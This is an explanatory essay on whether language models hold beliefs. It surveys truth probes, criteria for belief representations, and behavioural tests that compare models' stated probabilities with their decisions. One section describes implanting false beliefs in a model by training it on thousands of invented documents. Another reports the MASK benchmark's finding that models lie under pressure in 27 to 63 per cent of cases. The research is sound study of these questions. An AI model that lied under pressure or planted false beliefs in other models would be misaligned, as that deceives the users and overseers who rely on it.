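In a simplified example, a model has only two activations at a given layer. "Paris is in France" produces 3 and 2, and "Paris is in Peru" produces −2 and −3. Researchers give the probe many such pairs of numbers, each labelled "true" or "false". The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and outputs "true" if the total is above zero. Training adjusts the weights until most of the outputs match the labels. In this example, training might set both weights to 1, which gives totals of 5 and −5. The researchers then test the probe on a new sentence. If "Lima is in Peru" produces 2 and 3, the total is 5, and the probe correctly outputs "true".

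A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a model's activations. Its weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and if true statements lie towards one end and false ones towards the other, researchers call it a truth direction. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a linear probe that distinguished true statements from false ones with 94 per cent accuracy, using layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a fairly small model. In later layers, the information was either lost or no longer readable by a linear probe. A model may therefore give a wrong answer even though its earlier layers distinguish true from false.

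A high score might also mean that the probe has learned to solve the problem by itself. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tested for this by training identical probes on correct and random labels. The probes used the activations of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the probe trained on correct labels scored 88 per cent, while the one trained on random labels scored 28 per cent, close to chance with four answers. A linear probe scored only 32 per cent on the same task, so the failure of a simple probe doesn't show that the information is missing.

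### The first truth probes

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a truth direction without labelling sentences as true or false. They used pairs of contrasting sentences, only one of which could be true, and trained a probe to give each pair probabilities that added up to one. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on labelled sentences instead and reported high accuracy.

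Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that both methods failed to generalise in very basic ways. Azaria and Mitchell's sentences contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, which is roughly chance.

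The imaginary model with two activations shows how this could happen. Suppose that it produces these numbers for negated sentences:

| Sentence | Is it true? | Activations | Total | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is not in Peru | Yes | 3, −2 | 1 | True |
| Lima is not in France | Yes | 2, −3 | −1 | False |
| Paris is not in France | No | −2, 3 | 1 | True |
| Lima is not in Peru | No | −3, 2 | −1 | False |

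The probe gets half of them wrong. The first number is positive whenever the sentence is true, but the second has the opposite sign in negated sentences. Training a probe only on affirmative sentences therefore doesn't teach it to ignore the second number. Lennart Bürger and colleagues later found a similar arrangement in real models, with one direction for truth in general and another that depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative. This may not be the whole explanation, because Azaria and Mitchell's method still failed after the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

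Adding negations to the training data is easy, but other properties are harder to separate from truth. Most true sentences a researcher would think of using are also widely believed and easy to check online. A probe could have learned to detect either property instead of truth, and its score would look the same.

### Four criteria for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) propose four criteria for counting an internal state as belief-like. They treat all four as matters of degree.

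The first criterion is accuracy. If beliefs help to explain why a model does so well, they should mostly be true, at least on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed to identify anything accurate once the sentences included negations. Researchers can apply this criterion only to settled questions, so they can't use it to check a probe's result on whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct, even though they might want to know what the model thinks about that.

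Coherence requires that the state respect logic and not depend on wording. The state would fail this test if a probe classified "seven is larger than two" as true and "two is smaller than or equal to seven" as false. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model shouldn't treat "it is even" and "it is odd" as both very likely. Coherence is not enough by itself, because a state that tracks what is true in some imaginary world can be as coherent as one that tracks what is actually true. Herrmann and Levinstein think the method of Burns and colleagues proved fragile because it relied mainly on coherence.

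Uniformity requires a model to represent truth in the same way across subjects, such as cities and numbers. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found cases in which affirmative and negative statements about cities had different truth directions. Herrmann and Levinstein regard this as weak evidence against uniformity. They want uniformity partly because, without a shared truth direction, a probe trained on geography is of little use for reading a model's opinion of a job applicant. But a representationalist who thinks that people keep their beliefs in several separate stores has no obvious reason to require uniformity of machines.

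The fourth criterion is use, meaning that the state must help determine what the model writes, as a belief would. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a state that fails this criterion. A probe could read from the activations how expert the model's audience was, but changing that state did not change the model's answers as predicted, so the model apparently did not use the information.

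### Why the test is not purely internal

The use condition concerns behaviour, so researchers test it by changing the activations and seeing what the model writes. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to a user who asks how to stay dry, and a researcher then shifts the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false end of the truth direction. If the model stops recommending umbrellas, it was probably using those activations. In a similar test, Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true, altered the supposed truth representation, and measured how the probabilities of "true" and "false" changed.

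Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this is harder for belief than for grammar. If a researcher changes the representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" instead of "are". But an honest model and a deceptive one would use the same true belief to write opposite things. Chisholm and Geach's objection to behaviourism applies here too, because a belief's effect on what a model writes depends on whatever serves as the model's goals.

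Accuracy also has a precedent outside representationalism. Herrmann and Levinstein compare it to Davidson's principle of charity, which says that an interpreter of an unknown language has to begin by assuming that most of what its speakers believe about obvious matters is true. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model mainly because the behavioural evidence is poor. For example, economists can find out how confident a person is by offering her bets, but a language model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money.

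A dispositionalist could accept much of this. If a model would stop recommending umbrellas when its activations changed, that is one of its dispositions. The dispositionalist would deny only that this disposition has to come from one identifiable state, and would want to know about many of the model's other dispositions before saying that it believed anything.

### The criteria put to the test

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four criteria. They trained linear probes, with controls, on each model's residual stream (a running list of numbers that every layer adds to) and on its individual attention heads (the components that carry information from one word to another).

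Large models did well on accuracy. They also met the criterion of use, since steering their activations along a probe's direction reliably changed their behavior. Coherence was only moderate. On uniformity, probes trained on varied data found truth directions that stayed consistent across subjects. The results were most encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes according to some standard theories, such as minimal functionalism.

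The uniformity result suggests that some earlier probes failed because they were trained on too narrow a range of sentences, not because of the models. The evidence on use is not decisive, because a probe might have found a direction for what most people accept, and steering along it would probably change a model's answers too. Moderate coherence is also hard to judge without a comparison, because people's beliefs are not fully coherent either.

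### Representation or memory?

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that in at least some cases a language model does more than look up patterns memorised from its training text. A sceptic might say that lookup is all a model does, much as Block's machine looks up its replies, and that probes therefore find nothing resembling belief.

On his account, a state inside a system represents something if it meets four conditions. The state must carry information about the thing, and the system must be able to exploit that information. Doing so must enable the system to behave robustly in relation to the thing, meaning that small changes in the situation don't upset the behaviour. Finally, the state must play a causal part in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. A map of Toronto, for example, carries information about both the city's streets and the ink at the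 factory where it was printed, but it represents only the streets to a driver who uses it to find her way. Yetman thinks Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use would be more precise if it included the last two conditions.

Look-up tables can't generalise. A multiplication table that ends at 12 × 12 doesn't give the answer to 13 × 12, but someone who knows how to multiply can work it out. So researchers can test whether a model has memorised its answers by giving it problems that its training data can't have included.

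Kenneth Li and colleagues did this in 2023 with the board game Othello. They trained a small language model on lists of moves, without telling it the rules or showing it a board, and it made legal moves 99.99 per cent of the time. They then retrained it on games that left out a quarter of the possible lines of play. On ordinary games, including positions it could not have seen in training, it made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time.

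In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a model sixty colour codes with their names and asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34 per cent of the time. They then rotated the whole set, so that each name had a new code but the distances between colours stayed the same. The model could hardly have seen these pairs in training, yet it scored 36 per cent. When they shuffled the codes at random, it scored 13 per cent. This suggests that the model had learned something about how colours relate to one another, though it was still wrong most of the time.

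A defender of the look-up view could say that a language model uses a looser kind of table, which groups similar inputs together. With such a table, the model might translate "kitty" as *chaton* because the word shares letters with "kitten". Yetman replies that the groups themselves represent features of the input. This is fair, but representing the spelling of "kitten" is much less than believing something about kittens. Yetman leaves open whether the representations he finds amount to beliefs.

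### Training a model to believe something false

Researchers can also study what a model believes by trying to change its beliefs. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false claims, normally one at a time, in the model Llama 3.3 70B. Some concerned events too recent for the model to know about. Others were false but conceivable, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. The claims also included subtle technical errors (Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air) and blatant ones (gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square).

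They compared three methods. The simplest was a prompt. They had another model write twenty persuasive versions and kept the most effective one. The second was AlphaEdit, which alters the weights thought to hold a fact. In the third, they trained the model further on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the claim as true. They mixed these with the same number of ordinary web pages.

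Slocum and colleagues used three measures of how deeply the model held each claim. The first was generality, or whether the model used the claim in tasks that didn't mention it. In one case, the model was supposed to believe that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate how much a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. A model that believed the claim would use 450°F in all three tasks.

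The second measure was robustness. The researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. The third measure was whether the model's activations for the claim resembled those for statements it had learned in the usual way.

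A prompted model used the false claim in related tasks, but often gave it up when challenged, and its activations distinguished the claim from genuine knowledge. AlphaEdit did badly on all three tests. It often implanted one consequence of a claim without the others, which one might expect if many facts share the same weights, as they do in the network that Ramsey, Stich and Garon built. Models trained on documents often passed all three tests, and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent in the debate that the opponent was mistaken. In a further experiment with six claims, giving a reasoning model more time to think did not undo the training.

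The training worked least well for blatant falsehoods. A model trained to accept the wrong law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text. Its activations for the false law also differed from those for real knowledge. Schwitzgebel could describe this model as in between believing and not believing, as he does Juliet. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could say that it has two conflicting representations and uses them on different occasions. The experiment doesn't favour either description.

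Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers. A dispositionalist would object to leaving them out, because if a model can be in between believing and not believing something, ambiguous answers are part of the evidence that it is.

### A log of thoughts

These studies test one claim at a time. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sets the more ambitious goal of explaining AI systems in terms of their attitudes to propositions. Ideally, a program would do what Chalmers calls thought logging, keeping a running record of everything another system believes, wants and supposes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then the judgment, with 80 per cent confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move.

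Chalmers explains why knowing which concepts are active in a system isn't enough. If KILL and HUMANS are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition isn't enough either, because it also matters whether the system expects a war or is trying to start one.

A complete log of a system's attitudes may be impossible. A system that believes P arguably also believes "P or Q" for every Q, so the log would never end. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at a given moment, or the most important ones. This avoids the problem of tacit belief that troubled Fodor, but it leaves out most of what dispositionalists mean by belief.

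No current method comes close to producing such a log. An ordinary probe must be trained separately for each proposition, on examples where researchers already know the answer, and it is unclear how to build one for goals. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into simpler features, can find features that nobody was looking for, such as one in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. But most such features seem to correspond to concepts, not whole propositions. Jiahai Feng and colleagues made some progress in 2024 with probes that detect names and countries separately and then match them, which yields propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy." Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but this is not a reliable log because it often misdescribes how they reached the answer.

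Chalmers expects the project to take decades. He allows for "generalised" attitudes that don't require a mind, so even a thermostat could have a goal. A successful log would therefore not show that a system had beliefs in the ordinary sense.

### Does looking inside help?

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods like these are too fragile to show what a model believes. Researchers tend to find the concepts they look for. For instance, probes of the Othello model gave very different results depending on whether researchers labelled the squares "black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours".

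Their main worry is that probes can't rule out other explanations. People sometimes act on a claim without believing it, which philosophers call accepting it. A cautious builder may plan for a late delivery even though she thinks it will probably come on time. She accepts that it will be late because of what is at stake, and would stop if a delay didn't matter. Belief, by contrast, is supposed to respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts. A state of acceptance could still meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria by being mostly accurate, fairly coherent, present across many topics and useful in deciding what to do. To distinguish it from belief, researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe what changes.

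Friedman and Duede compare this with a dispute in neuroscience. In 2017, John Krakauer and colleagues argued that nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own. You have to know that birds fly before you can ask what feathers contribute. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to start with what models do in many kinds of conversation, with different prompts, tools and earlier text. They don't reject internal methods, but they doubt that these provide even the largest part of the explanation.

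The best reply is that researchers can combine the two, and already do. Chalmers accepts that correlations are easy to find, but points out that researchers can also intervene. When they altered the Othello model's activations to turn a black piece white, the model chose moves that suited the altered board. Researchers can also read a probe while they vary the stakes. The experiment on implanted facts came close to separating acceptance from belief. The prompted models acted on the false claim and then gave it up under pressure, as expected if they had only accepted it, and their activations differed from those of models that held on to it.

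This answers the charge that internal methods can't make the distinction, but it also supports Friedman and Duede's view that behaviour has to come first. Without the challenges and debates, nobody would have known what the difference in activations meant. Internal evidence is most useful when behaviour fits two explanations, as when a model gives a false answer and might be mistaken or lying.

A model's answers vary with the wording of a question, which is a problem for behavioural methods. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) therefore treats a belief as a hidden quantity that each answer reflects imperfectly.

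## Testing whether a language model's behaviour fits a belief

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, by the economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder, tests whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict what it will do. Suppose a model reads a patient's medical details. If it thinks she probably has kidney disease, it should state a high probability, recommend a test and accept a bet that she is ill. Smolin and Wilder use some of these responses to estimate a single number for how strongly the model believes she is ill, then use that number to predict the other responses.

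Some earlier behavioural studies only asked models questions. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) inferred beliefs from the accuracy and logical coherence of models' answers, and cited Schwitzgebel to support judging beliefs by behaviour. But Schwitzgebel's stereotypes include much more than what a believer says. A test that also asks models to make decisions fits his theory better, though it still covers only a few of the dispositions he lists.

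### Sixteen responses to one case

Smolin and Wilder gave models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model is given an American adult's age, weight, medical history and other details from a national health survey, but isn't told whether the person has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it is given a transcript of Werewolf, a party game in which most players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, but isn't told whether a certain player is one. In the third, it is given a description of two versions of a social-science survey experiment, but isn't told which produced the higher average response.

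The model gives sixteen responses to each case. Three are reports of how likely something is: a number, a choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice between ranges of probability. One is a plain decision, such as whether to recommend a kidney test. The other twelve are decisions with instructions about when to act. They come in groups of three, and the answers within each group should be the same.

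For example, the model may read that it should screen a patient if the chance of disease is at least 33.3 per cent, or that missing the disease is twice as bad as screening a healthy person. Or it may consider a bet at 2:1, which wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not. If the model thinks the chance of disease is 40 per cent, the bet is worth 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points on average, so it should accept.

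| Instruction | Chance of disease 40% | Chance of disease 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Screen if the chance is at least 33.3% | Screen | Don't screen |
| Bet: win 2 points if the patient is ill, lose 1 if not | Average gain of 0.2, so accept | Average loss of 0.1, so decline |
| A miss costs 2, a false alarm costs 1 | Screening costs 0.6 on average and not screening 0.8, so screen | Screening costs 0.7 and not screening 0.6, so don't screen |

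In all three, the right decision changes at a probability of one third. The other groups use bets at 4:1, 9:1 and 19:1, with matching costs, so the thresholds are 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models: Gemma 3 in three sizes (4B, 12B and 27B), Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra. They used only the cases in which a program could read all sixteen responses, which for Llama 3.1 70B on Werewolf was 63 per cent of cases. The results may therefore make the models that had most trouble following instructions look slightly better than they are.

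### The hidden number

For each case, Smolin and Wilder suppose that the model has a degree of belief, z, between 0 and 1. They never observe z directly. They assume that the probability the model states is z on average, with some random variation, and that it makes each yes-or-no decision j according to this equation:

logit Pr(a<sub>j</sub> = 1 | z) = α<sub>j</sub> + β<sub>j</sub> · logit(z)

Here a<sub>j</sub> = 1 means the model answers yes, for instance by choosing to screen. The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds. A probability of one third has odds of 1 to 2, so its logit is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. Using logits keeps the predicted probability between 0 and 1 for any values of α and β.

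The ratio of α to β determines the value of z at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no. β by itself determines how sharply its choices change around that value. Suppose that two models both switch at one third, but β is 3 for one and 0.5 for the other. The equation predicts that they will choose to screen this often:

| Degree of belief that the patient is ill | Model with β = 3 | Model with β = 0.5 |
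|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11% | 41% |
| 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 96% | 63% |

The first model comes close to following a rule. The second model's choices depend only slightly on what it supposedly believes.

Smolin and Wilder require β to be positive, so the model must become steadily more likely to say yes as z rises. They also keep the equation simple. If they let z relate to the responses in any way, a single number could account for any behaviour. An analyst could use z as a code, in which 0.311 stands for "states 20 per cent, recommends screening and declines every bet" and 0.312 stands for some other combination. Such a number would reproduce all the responses without being anything like a degree of belief.

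Requiring β to be positive rules out descriptions such as that Dora wants to get wet and thinks umbrellas attract rain. It also prevents an analyst from saying that the model thinks a patient is healthy and wants to screen healthy people. Wilder argues in *do llms have beliefs* that we can't avoid some standard of rational behaviour, because any behaviour makes sense given strange enough beliefs and preferences. He finds this frustrating, because neither people nor models fully meet such standards. His view is close to Dennett's. A dispositionalist who doesn't want to mention rationality could justify the requirement by saying that ordinary people would expect a believer's behaviour to meet it.

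### What the hidden number predicts

Smolin and Wilder used about four-fifths of the cases to develop the equations and tested them on the rest. In each new case, they estimated z from the three reports and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then estimated z from the decisions and predicted the reports. They measured how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in those models' responses. Predictions for weaker models scored much lower.

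In a harder test, they fitted the equation to two of the three kinds of instruction and used it to predict responses to the third, or fitted it to two domains and tested it on the third. The predictions stayed accurate for the best models, even when both the domain and the kind of instruction were new, but became much less accurate for the weaker ones. This is better evidence of belief than the first result, because a pattern can often be found to fit one set of responses, but here the equation also predicted kinds of decisions it had never been fitted to.

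They also tried describing each case with two hidden numbers instead of one, and allowing a more flexible relationship between z and the model's choices. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions.

Smolin and Wilder used a single stated probability to predict what the best models would do, and achieved over 90 per cent of the predictive success they got from using all the other responses. The stated probability was much worse at predicting what weaker models would do.

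The wording of the instructions also affected weaker models more. They often had to be more confident to accept a bet than to act under an equivalent threshold. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models, which also came closest to following the thresholds they were given. Smolin and Wilder don't call such effects irrational, since a person who dislikes gambling might behave the same way.

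Finally, they examined how much a model's opinion depends on the reasoning it writes. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason five times about each of 30 cases per domain, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning, and the rest arose even when the model started from the same reasoning. An observer could also predict decisions better from probabilities stated after the same reasoning, which suggests that separate conversations with one model can develop somewhat different beliefs.

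The test provides weaker evidence about lasting beliefs. The model presumably has no earlier information about the patient, and it writes out its reasoning before each of the sixteen responses, so it may estimate her risk afresh every time and arrive at roughly the same figure. Someone who quickly works out that 112 isn't divisible by 3 didn't necessarily believe this beforehand, and the model may likewise have had no opinion about the patient's risk until it was asked. If Schwitzgebel is right that a passing judgment is not yet a belief, the experiment mainly shows that the model tends to make consistent judgments.

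### Models that bet against their stated opinions

Other researchers have found that models often fail to act on what they say. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. They asked the models about open questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, such as whether a leading AI company would have at least $100 billion in revenue in 2027. Then they showed each model the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its beliefs.

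If a model gives an event a 70 per cent chance and the market gives it 60 per cent, the model should bet that the event will happen. The models bet on the side that matched their stated probability at most 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models bet on the opposite side more often than not. Most of the models bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin, so they seem to have understood the task.

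Even if the models revised their estimates when they saw the market's figure, that would not give them a reason to bet on the other side. A model that moves from 70 per cent towards the market's 60 still gives the event a higher probability than the market does, so it might bet less, or not at all.

Pal and colleagues also tested whether models revise their probability estimates correctly. Bayes' theorem can be used to calculate how confident someone should be after learning something new. Suppose a model estimates that a patient has a 30 per cent chance of having diabetes, and that 80 per cent of diabetics and 40 per cent of other people would have her test results. After receiving the results, it should put the chance at 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4), or about 46 per cent. The models' revised estimates differed from the correct ones by an average of up to 30 percentage points. For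 most models, the revised estimate predicted the diagnosis less well than the first, although it used more information.

In a third test, the researchers told models that their answers were wrong. A consistent model should defend the answers it is most confident about. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini mostly did so, scoring 0.84 and 0.88 on a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 0.44, even though it was a stronger model.

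### Knowing more than they say

Yamin, Tang, Wilder and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, found smaller mismatches in GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout. They asked each model how likely a patient was to have a condition, such as heart disease or diabetes. In a separate conversation, they asked it to choose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

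If a model's stated probability includes all its information about whether a patient is ill, its diagnosis shouldn't tell us anything more. Suppose a model gives a hundred patients a 30 per cent probability of being ill and diagnoses twenty of them with the illness. If those twenty turn out to be ill more often than the other eighty, the diagnoses contain information that the stated probabilities left out. Yamin and colleagues found evidence of this in all sixteen combinations of model and medical task. On average, adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 15 per cent for Llama-4 Scout and by 5 or 6 per cent for the other models.

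They also tested whether the models' choices changed steadily as the stated probability rose, which required no assumptions about the models' preferences. The choices clearly changed steadily in nine of the sixteen combinations. In six others, the results were compatible with steady change but didn't establish it, and Llama-4 Scout failed the test on children with fever.

The first finding doesn't have to mean that the models misreport their beliefs. If a model's opinion varies from one conversation to the next, as Smolin and Wilder found, then a stated probability and a decision are both noisy measurements of the same belief, and each adds some information to the other. This is a good reason to treat belief as a hidden quantity and estimate it from several responses.

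### Do the results conflict?

Smolin and Wilder conclude that belief is a useful idea for predicting capable models, while Pal and colleagues emphasise how badly models' actions fit their beliefs. Both can be right, partly because Smolin and Wilder's test is more forgiving. Suppose a model accepts 2:1 bets only when it states a probability above 70 per cent. It should accept them above 33.3 per cent, so it makes the wrong decision whenever it states a probability between the two. But its decisions still depend consistently on the probability it states, so an observer who learns this threshold can predict nearly all of them.

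Also, no model appears in more than one of the three studies, and Pal and colleagues mostly tested older or smaller ones. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that the choice of model matters, since their weaker models showed some of the same faults. But nobody can tell from these studies how much of the disagreement comes from the models rather than the tests.

Whether the model reasons before answering probably matters too. For the diabetes estimates, Pal and colleagues told the models to reply with a single letter, whereas Smolin and Wilder let them reason first. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simple game in which gpt-oss-20b has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. It measured how much worse the model's moves were than the best move given the model's apparent beliefs and preferences. On the paper's scale,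 the gap was 0.47 when the model had to move at once and 0.27 after it had reasoned. In a few cases, the model walked into a wall after correctly reporting that the wall blocked its way.

These figures are uncertain because the researchers had to infer the model's preferences from its moves. The inferred preferences predicted only 29 per cent of its moves before reasoning and 45 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among four directions. Some of the gap may therefore come from errors in the inferred preferences.

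The length of the task may also make a difference, and Smolin and Wilder tested only single decisions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models can revise their beliefs roughly as Bayes' theorem requires, but get worse at it as a game goes on. But *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that when models searched biochemical data for the best candidates over several rounds, the opinions they expressed agreed well with the candidates they chose.

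Failing to follow Bayes' theorem is a different fault from failing to act on one's beliefs. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several methods of getting models to update on new evidence. With some methods, the updates almost exactly matched Bayes' theorem. With others, the models seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, and they often did better on the task. Chen and colleagues explain that the theorem only governs how a model combines its starting assumptions, which may be wrong. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) adds that models often break the rules of probability when researchers collect their opinions in separate conversations, although stronger models are mostly coherent within a single conversation.

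People break these rules too, and we don't conclude that they have no beliefs. A dispositionalist can accept many errors about probability, because the stereotype for believing that a patient is ill hardly includes a perfect command of Bayes' theorem. Betting against one's own stated opinion most of the time is more serious, because if someone did this on every subject, we would have little idea what she believed.

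### Did GPT-4o experience dissonance?

A psychofunctionalist would want to know whether models obey the laws of human belief. In 2025 Steven Lehr, Mahzarin Banaji and colleagues tested one proposed law in *Kernels of Selfhood*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In two preregistered experiments, they had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then asked for its opinion of him. The opinion it gave shifted towards the position it had argued. The shift was much larger when the prompt implied that the model could choose which essay to write.

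Lehr and colleagues pointed out that this resembles cognitive dissonance in people. They suggested that the model has something that functions like a human sense of self, but did not claim that it is conscious or feels discomfort.

Jamie Cummins, Malte Elson and Ian Hussey replied that the effect was neither cognitive nor dissonance. One simpler explanation is that the essay was still in the context window when the model gave its opinion, and praise is likely to follow praise. This doesn't explain why the apparent choice mattered, since there was an essay in the window either way. But telling the model it may choose also changes the text in the window, and people who freely choose to praise somebody usually think well of them. A model that has learned this from its training text could produce the effect without any conflict between its beliefs.

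The psychofunctionalist has a further problem. The large replication in 39 laboratories found that having a choice made almost no difference to people's opinions, so GPT-4o fits the textbook account of dissonance better than the students did. If that account is wrong about people, GPT-4o isn't following a law of human belief when it conforms to it. It may have learned the pattern from the many books and articles that describe the older experiments.

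Even if the law were sound, one shared effect would be weak evidence that GPT-4o has beliefs in the psychofunctionalist's sense. A psychofunctionalist would also want to know whether the same kind of process produces the effect in people and in the model, and whether the model follows other laws too. One useful test would be to give the model an identical essay and tell it that somebody else wrote it. Another would be to ask for its opinion in a new conversation. A person who has changed her mind about Putin will usually still hold the new view the next day, but writing the essay doesn't change the model's weights, so nothing from it would carry over unless the system had some other memory.

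### Why a test for lying needs a test for belief

If Joe says there is no beer in the fridge, he is lying only if he believes there is some. If his flatmate wrongly told him it was all gone and he believed it, he is mistaken. So researchers who want to know whether a model lies first have to find out what it believes.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, try to do this with about 1,500 examples. Suppose a model has to write publicity for a politician who wants to claim that the American poverty rate in 2020 was below 5 per cent. The true figure was 11.4 per cent. The researchers record what the model writes. They also ask it neutrally about the poverty rate three times, and if the question has a yes-or-no answer, they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief, and they count the publicity as a lie if it contradicts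 that belief.

When a model's neutral answers disagree, Ren and colleagues record that it has no belief, and they don't count anything it says as a lie. This is right on their definition, but a confused model can then score well for honesty because it has few beliefs to contradict. They also calculated lying rates that exclude these cases. Larger models gave consistent answers more often.

Among the models listed, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 27 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. These models were current in early 2025 but have since been replaced. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate about the facts but tended to be less honest. A test that checked only whether their statements were true would not have distinguished accuracy from honesty.

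A lie also requires an intention to deceive. Ren and colleagues didn't test for this intention separately, but tried to build it into their scenarios by making it plausible that somebody would be misled. They avoided obviously fictional settings and prompts with new evidence that might have changed the model's beliefs. As a check, they later asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, using a prompt meant to remove the pressure. Its answers agreed with their results in 84 per cent of cases. This is mildly reassuring, but a model that can produce a false statement under pressure might also produce a false confession because the question seems to call for one.

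The model's readiness to give the false figure under pressure is one of its dispositions, so at first sight it counts against the claim that the model believes the true figure. A dispositionalist has to decide whether the pressure excuses the false answer, as a gunman's threat would excuse Joe's. If it does, the model believes the true figure and has lied. If it doesn't, the model may be in between believing and not believing, and it is also unclear whether it lied. Ren and colleagues effectively assume that the pressure is an excuse. That is reasonable when the model gives the true figure in every neutral setting, but less so if it also gives the false figure when it has nothing to gain.

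The tests of decisions have a similar limit. Yamin and colleagues warn that passing their test only means an observer couldn't distinguish the model from a roughly rational agent who sincerely held the stated belief. A clever enough model could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

### What a representationalist can accept

A narrow dispositionalist should count the best of these results as evidence that capable models believe things, because the models' reports, recommendations and bets fit together much as a believer's would, and knowing some of them helps to predict the others. She would still want to test more dispositions, since believing that a patient has kidney disease also involves being ready to mention it when somebody suggests a risky drug. A wide dispositionalist would add that none of the tests concern feelings.

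A spreadsheet could pass this test by working out a patient's risk of kidney disease from her age and medical history and then applying each of the twelve rules without a mistake. But it couldn't judge who is the werewolf, and it has none of the other dispositions of someone who thinks the patient is ill. A dispositionalist can therefore deny that the spreadsheet believes anything, as long as she doesn't treat passing this one test as sufficient for belief.

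A representationalist can accept every prediction Smolin and Wilder make and still deny that the model has the belief. Their hidden number summarises the model's responses, but their method does not show that a single state inside the model produces them all. Several thermometers in a room give nearly the same reading because the air is at one temperature, even though they share no parts. Likewise, a model might give sixteen consistent responses because it reads the same medical details each time, even if it uses a partly separate process for each response. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state.

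A representationalist could try to settle the matter by looking for a state that carries the model's opinion of the patient, changing it, and checking whether all sixteen responses change together. Okcu and colleagues tried something similar with moves in their game. When they gave the model reasoning from a different decision, its next move followed that reasoning. Altering its activations during the reasoning gave them only limited control over its move, although the activations contained much information about the game.

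The model had usually settled on a move about halfway through its written reasoning, and nearly always before it stated its choice. Something in the model must therefore have favoured that move before it appeared in the text, and the researchers may have altered the wrong activations. If instead the written reasoning guides the model and the altered activations do not, a representationalist might look for the model's beliefs partly in its context window, as she would look for Isabella's in a file.
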